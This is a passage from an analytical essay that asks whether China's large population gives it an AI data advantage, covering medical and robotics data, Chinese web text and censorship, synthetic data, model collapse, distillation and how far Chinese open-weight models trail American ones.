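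The medical results he cites came from a much smaller source. The president of Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai described a study that had followed 150,000 people for 15 years. One model from the study predicted serious heart problems over ten years with an AUC of about 0.78. Given one person who later had such a problem and one who didn't, the model would rate the first as higher risk about 78% of the time. A set of 25 proteins predicted death within ten years with an AUC of about 0.90.

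With 300 million patients, the company has data on 2,000 times as many people, but researchers couldn't have obtained either result from a single year of those records. To predict who will die within ten years, they need measurements from the start of the decade and a record of who was alive at the end. The protein test also requires blood samples that hospitals might not collect during an ordinary visit.

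Very large numbers of records are more useful for rare diseases. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a study of 150,000 people will probably include one or two patients, while records of 300 million people should include about 3,000. A developer couldn't learn as much from two patients as from 3,000, however many times it reused their records. This is probably the strongest case for a large population, if the records are accurate and somebody can combine them.

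Combining datasets is difficult in China too. Ran Guo, who wrote another part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, found that datasets differ in ownership, structure, format and labelling. China is testing secure rooms where organisations can build products from one another's data without seeing the originals, but companies are reluctant to put their most important data there. Guo also found that companies have no settled way to get paid for health AI, which gives them less reason to prepare records.

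### Robots and laboratories

Robot developers have no large existing stock of data to train on. A language model can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but a robot learning to fold a shirt needs records of how its own joints moved, what its sensors detected and whether the shirt ended up folded. Developers have to produce those records by operating robots or simulating them.

China makes a lot of robots, which could eventually give it more training data. Graylin and colleagues report that more than 200 robotics companies exhibited in Shanghai. They estimate that Unitree, a leading manufacturer, produced 30,000 to 40,000 four-legged robots and 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025. But a robot adds to the training data only if someone records what it does and sends the record back. Graylin thinks China has a lasting advantage in hardware but is constrained by software and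 training, especially for handling objects. He recommends judging Chinese robotics by progress in software instead of by the number of robots sold. On that view, Lee's forecast of 50-50 for autonomous AI still looks reasonable.

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, said that other countries, including adversaries, had raced ahead of the United States in collecting large amounts of scientific data. This gives little support to the argument that China's large population gives it a data advantage, because measurements of proteins, materials and stars come from laboratories and instruments. A country gets more of them by paying for research and making the results usable.

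As a remedy, the plan called for scientific datasets of "world-class" size and quality and proposed disclosure rules for federally funded researchers, the American Institute of Physics reported. Later that year, a presidential order set up the Genesis Mission, which Hujber describes as an effort to combine such datasets on one platform, drawing on universities, private companies and the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories.

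## What changed when AI began to learn from web text and synthetic data?

Large language models learn very little from the data on payments, meals and bicycle rides that Lee counted. Developers pretrain them mainly on public text, usually starting with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that the archive probably contains over 100 trillion tokens, though developers discard much of this as duplicate or worthless. Anyone can download the archive, so companies in Beijing and San Francisco can start with the same pages.

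This change supports Scharre's conclusion, because the number of people with phones in a country has little effect on how much text its developers can download. But it weakens one of his reasons, that data isn't fungible. General text comes closer to being fungible than anything Lee or Scharre discussed, since the same web pages help a model to translate, write programs and summarise reports.

Some of this transfer is surprising. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a general benefit from computer code. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Najoung Kim and two colleagues, which found that pretraining on code also makes models better at entity tracking. This means following how things change through a text, such as which box an object is now in.

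Developers also rely on transfer between languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a model for Burmese, Khmer, Thai and other Southeast Asian languages. The model's 150 billion tokens of extra training text included English and multilingual code, mathematics and science, to preserve and strengthen its reasoning. This choice shows that the developers expected transfer, but it doesn't show how large the effect was. The expectation is reasonable because a proof has the same steps in English as in Khmer.

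Chinese developers' models can therefore learn a great deal from English text. *CCI4.0* (2025), a Chinese-English training set, takes most of its English web text from a dataset that the American chipmaker Nvidia released openly. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Facts transfer between languages less well than reasoning does, so these developers probably need Chinese text mostly for fluent Chinese and for knowledge of China.

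### How much Chinese text is there?

Chinese text is scarce on the open web, but estimates of how scarce vary widely. The most quoted figure comes from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which in August put Chinese at 1.3% of websites and English at 49.5%. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses pages in Common Crawl instead and reports a Chinese share four times as high. *English@Web* is by OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online and thinks W3Techs is badly wrong.

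| Source | What it counts | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W3Techs | Websites, with one language for each | 49.5% | 1.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pages in Common Crawl, by main language | 45.1% | 5.2% |
| OBDILCI | Pages on the million most visited sites | 21.8% | 2.8% |
| OBDILCI | Pages on the whole web (an estimate) | 20.1% | 19.0% |

The W3Techs and Common Crawl figures differ partly because W3Techs counts websites and Common Crawl counts pages. W3Techs gives a huge Chinese forum the same weight as a one-page site, so Chinese pages on large sites add much more to Common Crawl's figures. According to OBDILCI, W3Techs also looks only at the most visited sites and judges each by its home page, so it usually counts a site in several languages as English.

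OBDILCI's own estimate of 19% is hard to accept as a measure of available text. The group defends it by noting that a language's share of web content has usually been between half and twice its share of internet users, and Chinese speakers made up 17.4% of users in 2024. That rule may well fail in China, where people do much of their writing inside apps. Common Crawl acknowledges that its archive contains too much English, but its figure is the most useful of the four for developers because it describes text they can get. Zhang and colleagues count about nine terabytes of English text and one of Chinese in each monthly crawl.

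Much of that one terabyte is spam. Zhang and colleagues took a 1% sample of the Chinese text in each February's crawl from 2021 to 2026, used a program to find the most frequent strings of characters, and had a language model sort them using web searches. In 2026, 79.5% of what they counted was polluted, up from 38% a year earlier. Most of the pollution came from pornography sites. The 2026 figure probably overstates how much of the text is useless, because the count includes only strings of three or more characters. Most common Chinese words have one or two, while spam repeats long stock phrases. Careful selection also removes nearly all the pollution, which was below 1% in five Chinese datasets that developers had built from better sources or filtered for quality.

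### Closed apps and censored pages

The apps that gave China its advantage in behavioural data also help explain the shortage of text. The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) reported that WeChat and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, don't share data with outside developers. Their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, may be able to train on some of what their users write, subject to China's privacy law. That would give two companies an advantage, but their Chinese rivals would be no more able to use the text than Google is.

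Books are another possible source of training data, but some Chinese publishers have started to forbid this use. Huaxia Publishing House printed a warning in a new translation that nobody may use the book to train AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, bought millions of printed books and destroyed them while scanning them.

Censorship reduces what people can publish and changes the mix of what remains. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compares 189.5 million Chinese documents in an open training set with articles scripted by the state and articles from a Communist Party study app. About 1.6% of the documents closely resembled these articles, roughly 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Of the documents that mentioned the party's plenums, its main policy meetings, 24% closely resembled the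 articles.

Such text affects models' answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The damage is probably much smaller in mathematics or programming, where there is little propaganda and English sources are plentiful.

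### Beijing's plan for 2028

The Chinese government treats data as something it has to build. In June 2026 its National Data Administration issued a plan with six lines of action, including expanding supply, improving labelling and getting more value from data, according to *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026). The April draft, *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (National Data Administration, 2026), set a goal of having "a number of" datasets by the end of 2028 that cover key fields and have proved useful in practice, but didn't specify how many.

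The draft plan asked leading companies to open datasets to the rest of their industries, called for experts to label data in their own fields, and encouraged developers to use simulations where real records are scarce or expensive. It also proposed widening fair use under copyright. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) found the final version more modest and suggested that officials were struggling with intellectual property. The Jamestown Foundation reported that a new national platform is meant to combine data from across the government for training AI, and that the datasets are also intended for the police and the social credit system.

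Most of this concerns factories, hospitals, vehicles and robots, so it would do little to increase the supply of ordinary Chinese prose. The draft describes a "data flywheel" in which applications produce data that improves models, much like the loop in Lee's slides. But Lee expected Chinese companies to start the loop with data they already had, while the government evidently thinks the data isn't ready.

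Officials already report rapid growth in China's high-quality datasets. The country had about 120,000 by the end of June, and their total volume had risen by more than 60% in three months to 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Petabytes are a poor measure of usefulness, since an hour of high-definition video can take up as much space as thousands of books. Growth that fast also suggests that organisations are partly registering data they already had.

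### Making training data with a model

Public text is limited everywhere. The Next Web cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's supply of good public text could run out within six years. Besides reading the same text several times, developers can make more of it. For programming, the process works roughly like this:

1. A model writes a large number of problems, each with a solution and a set of tests.
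2. A computer runs every solution and records which ones pass.
3. The developer discards the failures, along with near-copies and problems that are too easy.
4. A model trains on what is left, usually mixed with text that people wrote.

The second step explains why the method works best where a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem only once in twenty attempts. The developer can let it try a hundred times, keep the few solutions that pass and train the model on them, after which it should succeed more often. The check adds information that the model couldn't reliably supply itself. The training mix for *dQwen3.5* (2026) is half code and includes synthetic programs that its developers verified by running them. A computer can't check shoppers' tastes this way, so synthetic data is a much weaker substitute for the consumer records in Lee's argument.

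A second method has a model rewrite real documents. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes the development of a small German model, started with 84 billion tokens of German web text judged poor for teaching. It used Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open-weight model, to rewrite the text in the style of textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the resulting 73 billion tokens did about as well as models trained on higher-quality original text, and clearly better than one trained on low-quality text.

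South Korean developers have used synthetic data to make up for a shortage of good Korean text, a problem much like China's. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of about 19.7 trillion tokens, including 4.5 trillion written by models. The synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases of training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an American project that used even more synthetic data. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for a model by the start-up Arcee, including about a trillion in languages other than English.

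Producing those tokens required computing power and a model good enough to write them, but not a large population. As a rule of thumb, writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training a model of the same size on it, and developers also use computation to generate tokens they discard. Lee had said that a way to train AI with less data would neutralise China's advantage. Synthetic data has a similar effect because, although models still need trillions of tokens, far fewer have to come from people.

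China has plenty of strong models but is short of advanced chips, so it is not obvious whether the shift to synthetic data helps or hurts it overall. Rewriting text seems to suit China fairly well, because a model as small as Qwen3-8B can do it. Generating and checking long attempts at hard problems takes much more computing power, but Chinese developers do it anyway. Moonshot pretrained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, then used large numbers of synthetic examples to teach it to carry out tasks with software tools.

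### Can models live on their own output?

Repeatedly training models on text generated by earlier models can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. Rare content disappears first. If a dialect word appears in one document in 10,000 and a model reproduces that rate exactly, a sample of 10,000 new documents has about a 37% chance of not containing the word. A second model trained only on a sample without the word won't produce it, so the loss becomes permanent. Errors can build up in the same way, because each model learns to reproduce its predecessor's mistakes.

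The usual reply is that developers don't have to train this way. They can filter out bad text and include the original documents in every round, which brings the dialect word back each time. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, trained its latest main models on more than 32 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it removed mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of collapse. *K2-V2* (2025), which is unrelated to Kimi K2, describes using synthetic text sparingly in pretraining and deriving it from existing documents. This synthetic text included about 950 billion words of questions and answers.

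This reply is convincing for a single round that starts from human writing, which is what the German experiment tested, but there is less evidence about many successive rounds. Checking answers doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a thousand correct solutions can all use the same method. Human text therefore keeps some value as a source of variety, and a large and varied population could perhaps still help if its members write where developers can access the text.

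### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on data written by a stronger one. It is common and often done openly. The South Korean company SK Telecom used stronger open models alongside its own to write new training text, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Solar Open's developers used only open models, partly to comply with licences. Chinese developers have used American models too. The CCI4.0 team trained its quality filters on grades that Qwen and DeepSeek models gave to Chinese text, then tested the filters against 40,000 grades from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

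In 2026 American laboratories accused Chinese ones of distilling their closed models without permission. If they are right, some of the Chinese models' progress depends on American work, and a developer can get valuable training data from a rival's product without having many users of its own. That would count against Lee's argument, but it would also make an American lead in data harder to keep. Distillation better explains how a developer catches up than how it gets ahead, because a model trained on another model's answers mostly learns what that model can already do.

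### How far behind are Chinese models?

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones is a rough guide to how far China trails the United States. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of Chinese developers, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

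*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions can end up in their training data by accident. Epoch AI's index also relies on benchmark scores, so its four-month estimate may be too low for unfamiliar work. The index leaves out unreleased models from companies on either side.

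Even a gap of ten months would mean that the shortage of Chinese web text hasn't left Chinese developers far behind, and that China's enormous stock of consumer records hasn't put them ahead in the kind of AI that now matters most. The gap doesn't show how much of the remaining difference comes from data, because chips, model design and distillation also affect it. Kimi (2026) credits K3's improved efficiency to changes in the model's design and better "training and data recipes", and doesn't separate their effects. Measuring data's contribution would require training the same model with the same computing power on a Chinese company's data and then on an American one's, but the companies keep most of that data to themselves.
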